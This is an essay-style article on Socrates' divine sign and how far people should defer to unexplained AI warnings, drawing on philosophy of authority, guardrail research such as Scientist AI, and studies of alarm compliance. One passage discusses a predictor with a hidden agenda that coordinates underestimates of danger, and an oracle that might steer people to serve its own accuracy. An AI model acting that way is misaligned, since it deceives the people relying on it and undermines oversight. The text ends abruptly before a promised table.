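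John Partridge (2008), whose account Senn reports and disputes, thinks the sign began as a twinge with no content. It unsettled Socrates and made him reconsider what he was about to do, and he then found the fault by his own reasoning. He came to regard the twinge as a warning only after many such episodes. On this account, Socrates could build up a record of the sign being right without ever disobeying it, because he checked each early case by reasoning. But that check works only where reasoning could reveal a fault, and it could have revealed none in leaving a gymnasium. Senn objects that Plato's verbs are also too strong for a twinge, since the sign "holds back", "turns away" and "prevents".

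If Socrates lost almost nothing by obeying his sign, a modest record of sound warnings was enough reason to obey. Such a record would justify sitting down again in the gymnasium when the sign came. It could hardly justify giving up public life, but Socrates gave his own reasons for that decision.

### Whether obeying was a decision

Senn takes Plato's verbs literally and concludes that Socrates never decided to obey. On this reading, the sign stopped him the way a hot stove makes a person pull back a hand, and he reflected only afterwards that the reaction was a sign of something. The *Crito* principle governs decisions, so a reflex cannot break it.

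This explains why Socrates stopped, but not why he didn't then carry on. A minute after sitting down he could have got up again, just as someone who has pulled back from a stove can reach out a second time. Keeping out of politics for decades was certainly a choice. In both cases he needed a reason to keep obeying the sign, so we still have to explain why he obeyed a sign that gave no reasons.

Ehli finds none of the published solutions adequate, but he believes the problem can be solved and offers a new account on which obedience is rational. Brandt (2017), in *Socrates, the Daimonion, and Rational Trust*, also criticizes recent defenses of Socrates. He argues that they judge Socrates by an idea of rationality foreign to Plato, and that Socrates' trust fails even by that standard. Brandt instead proposes a perspectival standard, on which what is rational depends on the person's own point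 of view. Socrates can meet this standard more easily, since he never doubted that gods send signs. For the same reason, even if he meets it, someone who doesn't share his beliefs learns little about whether to trust such a voice.

### The silence at the trial

After the jury sentenced him to death, Socrates told the jurors who had voted for him that, remarkably, the sign had not opposed him when he left home that morning, when he came into court, or at any point in his speech. He concluded from this that his death was probably a good thing.

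This goes beyond trust in silence, because Socrates drew a conclusion about death itself. McPherran reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. The sign has often opposed Socrates when he was about to do something that would turn out badly.
2. It has done so even over trifles.
3. So it would very probably oppose him if something gravely harmful lay ahead.
4. Death is no trifle, and most people think it the worst of evils.
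5. So the sign would have opposed him if his death were likely to be bad.
6. It did not oppose him.
7. So his death is probably good.

The third step is the weak point, because we cannot tell from frequent warnings how many harms occurred without one. McPherran himself argues that the sign cannot have warned Socrates against every mistake, since Socrates admits to making some. The argument therefore works only if the sign was more reliable about grave harms than about small ones. That is plausible if a caring god sent it, but the record alone does not establish it.

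Socrates' conclusion also goes further than a sign that only forbids could support. If the sign stays silent before both good and harmless actions, its silence shows at most that his death is not bad. The 2006 BMCR reviewer observes that it may not show even that much about death in general, since the sign concerned what was good for Socrates. Brickhouse and Smith read the conclusion as limited to his own case. They take him to mean that dying now was better than anything else open to an old man with troubles ahead, while the jurors might well be better off alive.

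Scholars dispute how much weight Socrates gives the silence. He calls it a great *tekmērion*, which some translate as "proof". Vlastos prefers "indication", because Greek has another word for proof. He also points out that Socrates then argues separately that death is either like a dreamless sleep or a journey to where the dead live, and that neither is an evil. Vlastos thinks this argument would have been enough by itself. McPherran thinks the silence had already made Socrates almost certain and the argument confirmed his conclusion.

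The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the less charitable possibility that Plato and Xenophon explained the silence to save the sign's reputation. They may have believed that the sign infallibly protected their teacher, and then seen him sentenced to death without a warning from it. Whatever their motives, their argument makes the sign impossible to fault, because if silence before a disaster is taken as evidence that the disaster is really a blessing, nothing can count as a missed warning.

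### Why the sign only forbids

In Plato, the sign only ever issues prohibitions. One possible explanation is that a prohibition can keep Socrates from making a mistake while still leaving him to decide what to do next.

McPherran gives an answer of this kind, which he admits is speculative. Frequent instructions would interfere with Socrates' ability to make his own decisions, while frequent warnings hardly would. McPherran compares life to a race in which a god may encourage or warn us but should not run for us. The sign also resembles Socrates' method, in which he shows people that they do not know what they claim to know and leaves them to look for the answer.

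One objection is that Socrates did get positive instructions from the gods, through dreams and oracles. McPherran replies that these came as riddles, which Socrates had to work out and could learn from. A clear and frequent voice telling him what to do would have spared him that work. The explanation is less convincing when there are only two options. When the sign forbade Socrates to leave the gymnasium, it in effect told him to stay, though he could still choose what to do there.

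### The oracle he tested

Socrates treated the oracle at Delphi differently. His friend Chaerephon had asked Apollo's priestess there whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and she answered that no one was. According to Plato (*Apology* 21b–23b), the answer baffled Socrates, who was sure that he was not wise and that the god would not lie. After puzzling over it for a long time, he went looking for someone wiser so that he could bring the oracle a counterexample.

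Socrates questioned politicians, who thought they knew a great deal and did not. Poets said many fine things but could not explain them. Craftsmen knew their crafts, but thought this made them wise about the most important matters too. Socrates concluded that the god had used him as an example to show that the wisest person is whoever, like him, recognises that human wisdom is worth little.

The oracle was easier to test than the sign. Its answer was a statement that conflicted with something Socrates believed about himself, whereas the sign contained no statement. No action depended on the answer, so he could take his time. Above all, he could test it by talking to people, but he could have tested the sign only by disobeying it. Even with the oracle, he doubted his own understanding of the answer rather than the god's truthfulness.

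Senn thinks Socrates tells the Delphi story to mock his accusers. He says an oracle, like the sign, is not an argument, so it could not have moved Socrates to begin his enquiry. If Senn is right, the story is poor evidence of how Socrates handled divine messages. But in the *Phaedo*, where no accusers are present to mock, Socrates treats his dream in much the same way, trusting its source and revising his reading of it.

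## Deciding how much authority an unexplained AI may have

Socrates obeyed the divine sign even when he had his own reasons to go ahead. People can likewise treat an AI warning as decisive, or they can weigh it against other considerations. Philosophers have long studied this choice for human authorities such as judges and experts. Their tests also apply, though not completely, to opaque AI systems, whose workings people cannot follow.

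### When a directive replaces a person's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. His normal justification thesis holds that a directive binds someone if following it makes them more likely to do what they already have reason to do than using their own judgment would. He adds that the authority should base its decision on those same reasons, and that the decision then replaces them. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator defeat the purpose if they later reopen the argument and count the ruling as one more point in it. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz's remark that such a decision "is not just another reason to be added to the others".

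Suppose a customer can tell scam calls from honest ones 80% of the time, a detector is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 calls, the customer and detector will disagree on about 26, and the detector will be right on about 18 of those. A customer who overrules the detector every time they disagree will still be right 80% of the time, while one who always follows it will be right 90% of the time.

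Raz allows for exceptions by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds many whole numbers and one decimal fraction and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong without redoing the sum, though the error may be small. Fable 5's safeguards made a clear mistake when they sent the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model. If the customer overrules the detector only in the five cases out of 100 that look like clear mistakes, and is right about four of them, accuracy rises from 90% to 93%.

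An accurate system can still fail Raz's test, because the test compares the system with a particular person. The same alert may have authority over an ordinary customer but not over a fraud investigator. The Dane County trial, for instance, gave no grounds for letting the pretrial tool replace the judges' judgment.

Someone who receives a warning without an explanation also can't tell whom it is meant to protect. A refusal may protect the user, or a third party whom the user has reason not to harm. If it only protects the company from bad publicity, it isn't based on any reason the user has.

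Raz's theory also has a knowability condition. Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that this condition requires people to be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises Raz's theory over the condition, but the condition suits opaque systems well. Under it, an excellent detector has no authority over a customer who cannot find out that it is excellent.

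Even a detector that meets all these conditions may have no right to command. In *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Star and Delmas discuss Stephen Darwall's challenge to Raz. Darwall bases authority on the standing to make demands of another person. A client may do best by following a good investment adviser, but the adviser can't demand it. This matters most when a system blocks an action. A customer may do best to hang up whenever the phone gives an alert, but that alone does not entitle the company to have the phone hang up for them. The company needs a further justification, such as the customer's consent or a danger to other people.

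### Acting on a warning without believing it

Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She thinks a person should adopt an authority's belief if they conscientiously judge that it is more likely to survive their own reflection than a belief they worked out alone. The authority's belief then replaces the person's own reasons. If the authority had believed something else, the person would have had reason to believe that instead. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense, so a scam detector could be one too.

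Most of the warnings in the earlier worked example were false, but they were still worth obeying when the harm was serious enough. Such a detector can have authority over what people do without having authority over what they believe about the call. Its message should be "Hang up and ring your bank" rather than "This call is a scam", which would usually be false.

### Evidence the system did not have

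Several philosophers reject the idea that an authority's view should replace a person's own reasons. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, argues that this policy has bad results. Lackey (2016), in *To preempt or not to preempt*, argues that no general policy works, whether people always add the authority's reasons to their own or always replace their own with the authority's.

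In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that the objections are stronger when the authority is an AI system. A human expert may hesitate or get confused, which alerts the listener that something is wrong, but an AI system often gives no such clue. Users may also assume that a system with a good record has already considered everything they themselves know.

Lange proposes instead that users defer to a reliable system by default, except when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a reason that plausibly did not factor into the system's output.

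When a system gives no reasons, it is hard to know what it considered, but knowing what information it receives may be enough. A phone that monitors speech on a call has no information about whether the customer asked the bank that morning to ring back. Suppose such a request is 20 times as common before honest calls as before scams. In the worked example, the request then lowers the odds of a scam after a warning from 18:49 to 18:980, a probability of under 2%. But the detector may already have taken into account how professional the caller sounds, so a customer who treats that as further evidence of honesty risks counting it twice.

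Vendors could make unexplained warnings easier to judge by publishing what information the system uses. This would not tell scammers which phrase to change to avoid a warning.

Lange expects few current AI systems to qualify for deference by default. The closest are narrow medical-imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation and give doctors a way to question odd results.

### Whether reliability is enough

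Alex London defended opaque medical AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) by comparing it with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also had to abandon treatments that had a convincing theory behind them. London concludes that testing a system carefully in its intended use matters more than being able to explain it.

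Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma take a similar view in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). As Lange summarises it, trust in AI depends on the reliability of its outputs and does not necessarily require transparency. They count validation, robustness tests and the system's history of successes and failures as evidence of reliability. They do not conclude that doctors must act on every output.

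A system may be reliable only under the conditions in which people tested it. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. As Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), one model learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, but only because the hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Sending them home would have removed the care that kept them alive. The researchers spotted the rule because they could read that model. A neural network was more accurate, but it might have learned the same pattern without anyone seeing it, so they decided not to use it on patients.

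A test on old records would not have caught the error, because those records contained the same pattern. London's stricter standard requires a test of the intended use. But if nobody had read the rule first, such a test could have revealed the error only by putting asthma patients in danger.

Another reply is that users of an opaque system cannot recognise the exceptional cases in which it is wrong. The comparison with drugs supports London here. Doctors learned from case records not to give aspirin to children with certain viral infections, although nobody fully understands how it harms them. A warning system could likewise come with a list of known exceptions. But the list would grow only as people discovered errors, and they seldom discover false alarms when everyone obeys the system.

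Kate Vredenburgh's objection in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) would apply even to a perfectly accurate system. She argues that institutions with power over people owe them explanations, because people need to know the rules to plan around them and to contest mistakes. This claim is weak when a customer can dismiss a phone alert but much stronger when a bank freezes an account, and the law already protects some claims of this kind. The bank could often satisfy the customer's claim by naming the rule it applied and the evidence that would change its decision, without revealing how its detector works.

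### What moral deference leaves out

Some warnings are about what is wrong rather than what is risky, as when a chat model refuses to help write a cruel message. Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that deferring on moral questions has a drawback even when the advice is right. In her example, Eleanor enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she can't explain why or work out what follows for wearing leather. Hills thinks morally worthy action requires responding to the reasons that make something right or wrong, and Eleanor isn't doing that when she turns down a steak.

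Paulina Sliwa argues in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that asking for moral advice can be responsible, for instance when people know that self-interest is distorting their judgment. Someone about to hurt another person should also stop when given good advice, even before understanding the reason for it, because the victim's safety matters more than the quality of the person's motive for stopping.

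A person can also obey a warning and keep thinking about it. Eleanor can skip the steak tonight and read about the ethics of eating animals tomorrow. Hills's argument is therefore a stronger reason to keep thinking after heeding a warning than to ignore the warning. The drawback she describes grows if a person keeps obeying and never works out the reasons, as Brickhouse and Smith thought Socrates did with his sign.

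### What "oracle" means in AI

Writers on AI use the word "oracle" in several ways. In theoretical computer science, an oracle is a black box that always answers a program's questions correctly. *AI-Oracle Machines for Intelligent Computing* (Wang, 2024) proposes replacing this oracle with AI models, whose answers are not guaranteed to be correct.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) use "oracle" for chat models that people treat as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether a relationship is right for them. They analysed 68,000 public prompts and 140,000 donated by 52 participants, and found that this use had increased. Participants underestimated how much they did it and were often dissatisfied when they saw the analysis. Raz thinks authority does not extend to matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and many of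 these personal questions may be of that kind.

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined oracles as a way to use a very capable AI without letting it act in the world. They considered an oracle safer than an AI that acts freely, but still dangerous, because its answers influence what people do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an oracle that maximises its long-term accuracy, which might steer people towards a more predictable world. Some predictions also come true because someone makes them, and an oracle might have several such predictions to choose from.

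### A guardrail that blocks risky actions

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no goals of its own. One use for it is as a guardrail that checks what another AI is about to do, which makes it more like Socrates' sign than like the oracle at Delphi. It would work in three steps:

1. Identify the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
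2. Estimate the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them.
3. Reject the action if that probability is above a threshold.

Because one plausible interpretation is enough to count against an action, this guardrail would miss fewer harms but give more false alarms.

The threshold has to be very low if the guardrail checks many actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent? (2024)* tested earlier versions of the guardrail in a simple simulation in which a harmful choice could kill the agent. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail that estimated the risk from experience prevented every death at low thresholds but allowed many at higher ones. Even a "cheating" guardrail, which knew the true risks, allowed many deaths at a threshold of 10%. Small risks add up, so if 25 actions each carry an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one harm is 93%. Keeping the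 total risk below 1% over 1,000 actions would require a threshold of about 0.001% for each action.

The latest version of the theory, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), instead compares the odds of harm if the system releases an output with the odds if it withholds it. The guardrail blocks the output when releasing it would multiply the odds by more than a set factor. If harm is 90% likely either way, blocking the output achieves nothing. This rule would allow it, whereas a fixed limit on risk would block it. The drawback is that the rule treats a rise in risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 the same as a rise from 1% to about 9%.

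Such a guardrail can give reasons with its warnings. The 2025 proposal makes it a core safety requirement that people understand why the system reaches its decisions, and the 2026 version can return the intermediate statements behind an estimate. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network may also contain beliefs that it cannot express in words.

Some working guardrails already give reasons. *OSGuard (2026)* describes one for agents that operate computers. It labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, and gives a brief reason when it blocks one. The agent uses that reason to propose a different action. But the benchmark scores only the labels, so a high score does not show that the reasons are accurate.

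Bengio and colleagues also try to show that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with a hidden agenda. To cause serious harm, such a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove that, under their assumptions, the probability of getting one is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up, before training, at any given level of training error. The second is the factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that the product is small but have not measured it. LawZero, the non-profit behind the project, acknowledges in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the argument does not cover honest one-off mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents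 built on top of the predictor. Even if the proof holds, a user would still need to know the guardrail's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. In September 2026, LawZero announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini. Under London's standard, nobody has a reason to defer to Scientist AI until it has a record as a guardrail.

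### How far an AI warning resembles the divine sign

The guardrail and Socrates' divine sign both discourage actions and largely leave the next step to someone else. If the guardrail also gives no reasons, the people who rely on it have to judge it by its track record, as Socrates judged the sign.

But an AI system's warnings may serve its owner's interests. Socrates could reason that a good god would not deceive him, whereas a customer whose banking app flags transfers to a rival bank can't tell whether the warning protects their savings or the bank's deposits. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, LawZero says it became a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressure. But it now depends on two governments for much of its money.

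The sign came to one man, but an AI system may warn millions of people, and a single flaw can mislead them all. Cheng and colleagues also worry that a few providers will gain too much influence over people's values and judgments. But many recipients can pool their evidence. If 1,000 customers each check three warnings and find no errors, together they can put an upper limit of about 0.1% on the share of false warnings, which none of them could do alone. Some customers will also ignore warnings, so others can see what happens to people who disobey.

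An AI system's track record is weaker evidence of its reliability after an update. Socrates believed the voice he heard at 70 was the one he had heard as a child, but a company can replace its model overnight, and a thousand correct warnings from the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. The vendor can reduce this problem by running both versions on the same past cases and publishing where their results differ.

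The most important difference is that people can audit an AI system. Socrates could not summon the sign, and he could have tested it only by disobeying. An auditor can run a copy of a detector on thousands of cases with known outcomes, then change one detail at a time to see what triggers a warning. The auditor can also examine reasons that the company keeps secret from scammers. Someone who gets a warning without reasons can then rely on the audit, much as lift passengers rely on a safety inspection. If outside auditors have no access, users have to trust the company's account of how well the system works.

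## Predicting how people respond to repeated warnings

Even an audited detector protects people only if they act on its warnings, and they may stop after enough false ones. The earlier calculations mostly compared people who obey every warning with people who obey none. In practice, people obey some warnings, depending on the errors they have seen, how busy they are and what else they know about the case.

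### False alarms and misses

Meyer's distinction between compliance and trust in silence implies that false alarms and misses should affect people differently. A sensible person decides whether to obey a warning by how often warnings are right, and whether to relax during silence by how often silence is right. In the worked example, warnings are right 18 times in 67 and silence is right 931 times in 933. Extra false alarms make warnings less reliable but barely change the reliability of silence, while extra misses mainly make silence less reliable. So a pilot whose ice detector often gives false alarms should become slower to respond to it, but has no new reason to check the carburettor while the detector is silent. A pilot whose detector has missed ice should check during silence and still respond at once to an alert.

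*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this prediction on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The student had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group worked without help, and another had a spoken alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. A fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

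Misses had the predicted effect. Students whose alarm missed failures tracked the target worse than those with the perfect alarm, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. But when their alarm did sound, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect alarm.

False alarms worsened how students responded both to the alarm and to its silence. Students who had experienced false alarms were worse overall at detecting failures than students with no alarm. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while students with no alarm noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds. They also tracked the target poorly before any alarm had sounded, even though their alarm never missed a failure.

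Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses, and therefore think badly of the whole system. The students may also have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm, since alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. Dixon and colleagues doubt this, because looking early should have made the students faster, and they were slower. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, found the same asymmetry in a different task, where false alarms affected how people responded to both alarms and silence, but misses affected only their trust in silence.

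A sensitive threshold therefore has a drawback that the earlier calculations left out. People who have seen many false alarms may keep checking for danger themselves, and lose the time the system was supposed to save.

### Crying wolf and matching probabilities

People respond less to warnings after false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), Shlomo Breznitz described experiments in which people expected an electric shock that the experimenter then called off. They showed less fear when the threat came again.

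People seldom stop responding altogether. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants answered alarms roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

Matching, or responding to alarms only as often as they are true, is a poor policy, even though it feels like a fair compromise. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones. Someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% of alarms is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

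The same thing happens when one mistake is worse than the other. The table shows the expected losses from the 67 warnings in the worked example, counting each needless abstention as a loss of one unit.

| Policy | Loss if a harm is four units | Loss if a harm is two units |
|---|---|---|
| Obey all 67 warnings | 49 | 49 |
| Ignore all 67 | 72 | 36 |
| Obey 18 of them at random | 66 | 39 |

Matching mixes the two simple policies, so its loss always falls between theirs.

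This argument assumes that the warnings all look alike to the person who gets them. Someone with other information might also obey 18 of the 67 warnings, but choose the 18 that are true and lose nothing. A response rate that matches the precision could therefore reflect either guesswork or excellent judgment.

Alert fatigue is related to the cry-wolf effect, but it comes from the number of warnings rather than from their being wrong, so even accurate warnings can cause it if there are too many to read. The two usually occur together, because a system that gives many false alarms also gives many warnings.

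### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings offer a test outside the laboratory, with much higher stakes. The US National Weather Service reports a "false alarm ratio", which is the share of warnings that are false, not the false-alarm rate. The national ratio is about 75%, so the warnings' precision is about 25%, close to that of the detector in the worked example.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes up to 2004 killed more people in areas with more false alarms. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. The paper also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties about equally, which suggests that the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes. But casualty records do not show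 whether victims ignored a warning, and places where tornadoes are hard to forecast may be more dangerous for other reasons.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people in 17 counties within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning and asked what they had done. They compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over three years. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to act. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher lowers the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

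False alarms may not have caused this difference. Only 11% of the people sampled responded, and Trainor and colleagues themselves urge caution. The 804 respondents came from only 17 counties, each with a single false alarm ratio, so anything else that differed between the counties could explain the result. For example, some counties had violent tornadoes and others had none.

People did not seem to know how often their warnings were false. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of the counties more than half of warnings were false. The official false alarm ratio predicted whether people took action, but their own ratings did not. If false alarms made people less likely to act, it was not because they had estimated the share of warnings that were true and responded at that rate.

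A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 adults online in the south-eastern United States. On average, participants guessed that 39% of local warnings were false, but the true figure for their counties was about 87%. The true figure did not predict whether participants reported acting on a warning, and those who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report doing so. However, the study relied on participants' memories, and about 30% of them lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, which left less variation to study.

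Lim and colleagues also asked how people react to a false alarm. About 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. They mainly felt relief and gratitude, and their anger did not increase.

The difference between the laboratory and the field may depend on whether people find out afterwards that a warning was wrong. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had been right. Nobody tells a household that a tornado warning was false, and to them a tornado that touches down ten miles away looks much like one that never formed. If so, people should stop complying with AI warnings soonest where they can see the mistakes at once, as with Fable 5 and the protein question. Customers who hang up on their real bank after a warning may never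 discover the mistake, so they have less reason to become sceptical.

People who stay put may also be acting sensibly. A tornado warning counts as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area, so a particular house may not be hit even when the warning is correct. Sheltering takes so little effort that it is usually still worthwhile, but leaving a mobile home to find shelter elsewhere takes more.

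### Medication alerts

Clinicians override most medication alerts in many hospitals. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found override rates from 49% to 96%. They added that overriding an alert may often be justified.

Karen Nanji and colleagues examined that possibility in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014). Clinicians had overridden 53% of about 157,000 alerts, and reviewers judged roughly half of those overrides appropriate. The average concealed a large difference between types of alert:

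| Alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has a recorded allergy | 77% | 92% |
| The patient's kidneys call for a different drug or dose | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often. Reviewers judged nearly all the allergy overrides to be right, perhaps because many of the patients had already taken the drug safely, but nearly all the kidney overrides to be wrong. A hospital that looked only at override rates would treat the two as the same problem. The reviewers had time to study the records, though, so an override they faulted may have looked reasonable to a doctor in the middle of an appointment.

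### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Delaying treatment is dangerous, so many hospitals use software that searches patient records for early signs and alerts staff.

In *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (2019), Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues studied one such system at a teaching hospital in Philadelphia. Five months after the system was introduced, they surveyed the nurses and the providers (doctors and advanced practitioners) responsible for the patients who had triggered 362 alerts. Nurses responded for about half of the alerts and providers for about 30%. Within six hours of the alert, 42% of these nurses and 16% of the providers considered it helpful. Only 30% of the nurses and 9% of the providers said that it had changed the patient's care.

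The detector was not obviously at fault. *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, a conference abstract about the same system, reports a likelihood ratio (the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate) of 13, so an alert would raise a 3% risk of severe sepsis to about 29%. But a correct alert may change nothing if the doctor has already noticed the problem. When the alerts arrived, 40% of the providers thought their patient had sepsis, compared with 13% of the nurses, so the providers may have had less to learn from the alerts. The survey figures are all self-reported, and the clinicians who didn't answer may have felt differently.

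Clinicians have better grounds for doubting other sepsis systems. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) reviews an independent test of a widely used commercial model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model had a hit rate of 33% and a false-alarm rate of 17%, so an alert only about doubled the odds of sepsis. Its precision was 12%, or roughly seven false alarms for every true one.

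Whether a clinician should obey such an alert depends on what obeying involves. Checking on the patient takes a few minutes and is worth doing for a one-in-eight chance of sepsis. Starting antibiotics on the alert alone is much harder to justify, and Azamfirei and colleagues advise against making it automatic. A clinician who checks the patient and then gives no treatment has taken the alert seriously, but a computer record may list this as an override.

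Prompt attention to better alerts may save lives. Azamfirei and colleagues also describe a study of another system, TREWS, that covered 6,877 patients with sepsis in five hospitals. Patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment for other differences. Patients were not randomly assigned to receive a prompt response, so the faster clinicians may also have given better care in other ways.

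Staff may also fail to use an alert because they do not know what it offers. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) surveyed junior doctors at a hospital where the sepsis alert links to an "advisor" tool. Of the 80 who knew about the alert, only nine had ever used the advisor, and 23 did not know they could open it from the alert. Reducing the number of alerts would not help them, but better training might.

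### Security analysts

Security analysts face a similar stream of alerts, many now ranked by AI. In Malamas and Koutras (2026), *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, participants sorted simulated security alerts with an AI tool that recommended a severity level for each one. Some of the recommendations were misleading by design.

Participants tended to settle into one of two habits. After seeing the tool get several alerts right, some accepted its recommendations faster, checked them less, and called their decisions "obvious". Others reacted to an early mistake by checking everything and often overriding the tool, even after it had improved. Serious failures changed people's habits more than gradual improvement did. Participants, including some who had been sceptical, were also more likely to accept a recommendation in confident language.

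The evidence that the early errors caused the scepticism is weak. Everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so the two groups may have differed from the start in how suspicious they were or how quickly they noticed mistakes. Some participants were not professional analysts, and professionals might have recognised a misleading alert sooner. If early errors do have lasting effects, a company should fix a detector's worst mistakes before anyone sees its warnings, perhaps during a shadow trial.

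### Telling people what the system considers

Designers can try to improve people's responses without changing the warnings by describing the system in advance. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested this with a simulated ship and an aid called Caskade, which recommended turning left or right to avoid a collision. Caskade's advice was fuller than a bare warning, but participants still had to decide whether to comply.

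In an earlier study, participants often rejected Caskade's advice to turn left because they had learned a rule of navigation that favours turning right. Pharmer and colleagues therefore changed Caskade to take the rule into account and told 72 students about the change before they began. The students followed correct advice to turn left 61% of the time, up from 48% in the earlier study, and all correct turn advice 72% of the time, up from 66%. They apparently accepted that there was a reason when Caskade's advice broke the rule, although the advice never included it.

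This evidence is weaker than it looks. The article compares these students with an earlier group, but both the aid and the instructions had changed, so nobody can say which made the difference. The article also gives higher compliance figures for the earlier study elsewhere (71% overall and 63% for left turns), which makes the size of the gain uncertain. Its statements about whether the students steered more safely as a result are contradictory. The students also followed Caskade's wrong advice 68% of the time, almost as often as its correct advice.

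In a second experiment, 56 students all received the advance description, and half of them also saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation. Students who saw the confidence figures complied 75% of the time and the others 72%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The students who saw the figures did not steer more safely either.

The particular confidence figures may be part of the explanation. Caskade was always right on easy problems and wrong 41% of the time on hard ones, but its stated confidence varied only from 65% to 80%. A student who took the figures at face value would have trusted the advice too little on easy problems and too much on hard ones. Both groups also saw their score after every trial, and both complied less as the problems got harder, from 81% on easy ones to 64% on hard ones, so they may have learned from experience most of what they could have learned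 from the confidence figures.

Still, other experiments support the same conclusion. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) found that showing people more of an aid's workings made them faster and more accurate, but showing them its confidence had no net effect. People relied less on low-confidence recommendations, but they rejected some good advice as well as bad. The earlier argument for showing confidence levels may therefore hold only if the levels are well calibrated, and perhaps only after people have practiced using them.

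### Telling justified dismissal from fatigue

A company that deploys a warning system will usually see what share of warnings people dismiss, but it can learn little from that share alone. Suppose people dismiss 42 of the 67 warnings in the worked example. The table compares a group that dismisses warnings for good reasons with one that dismisses them at random.

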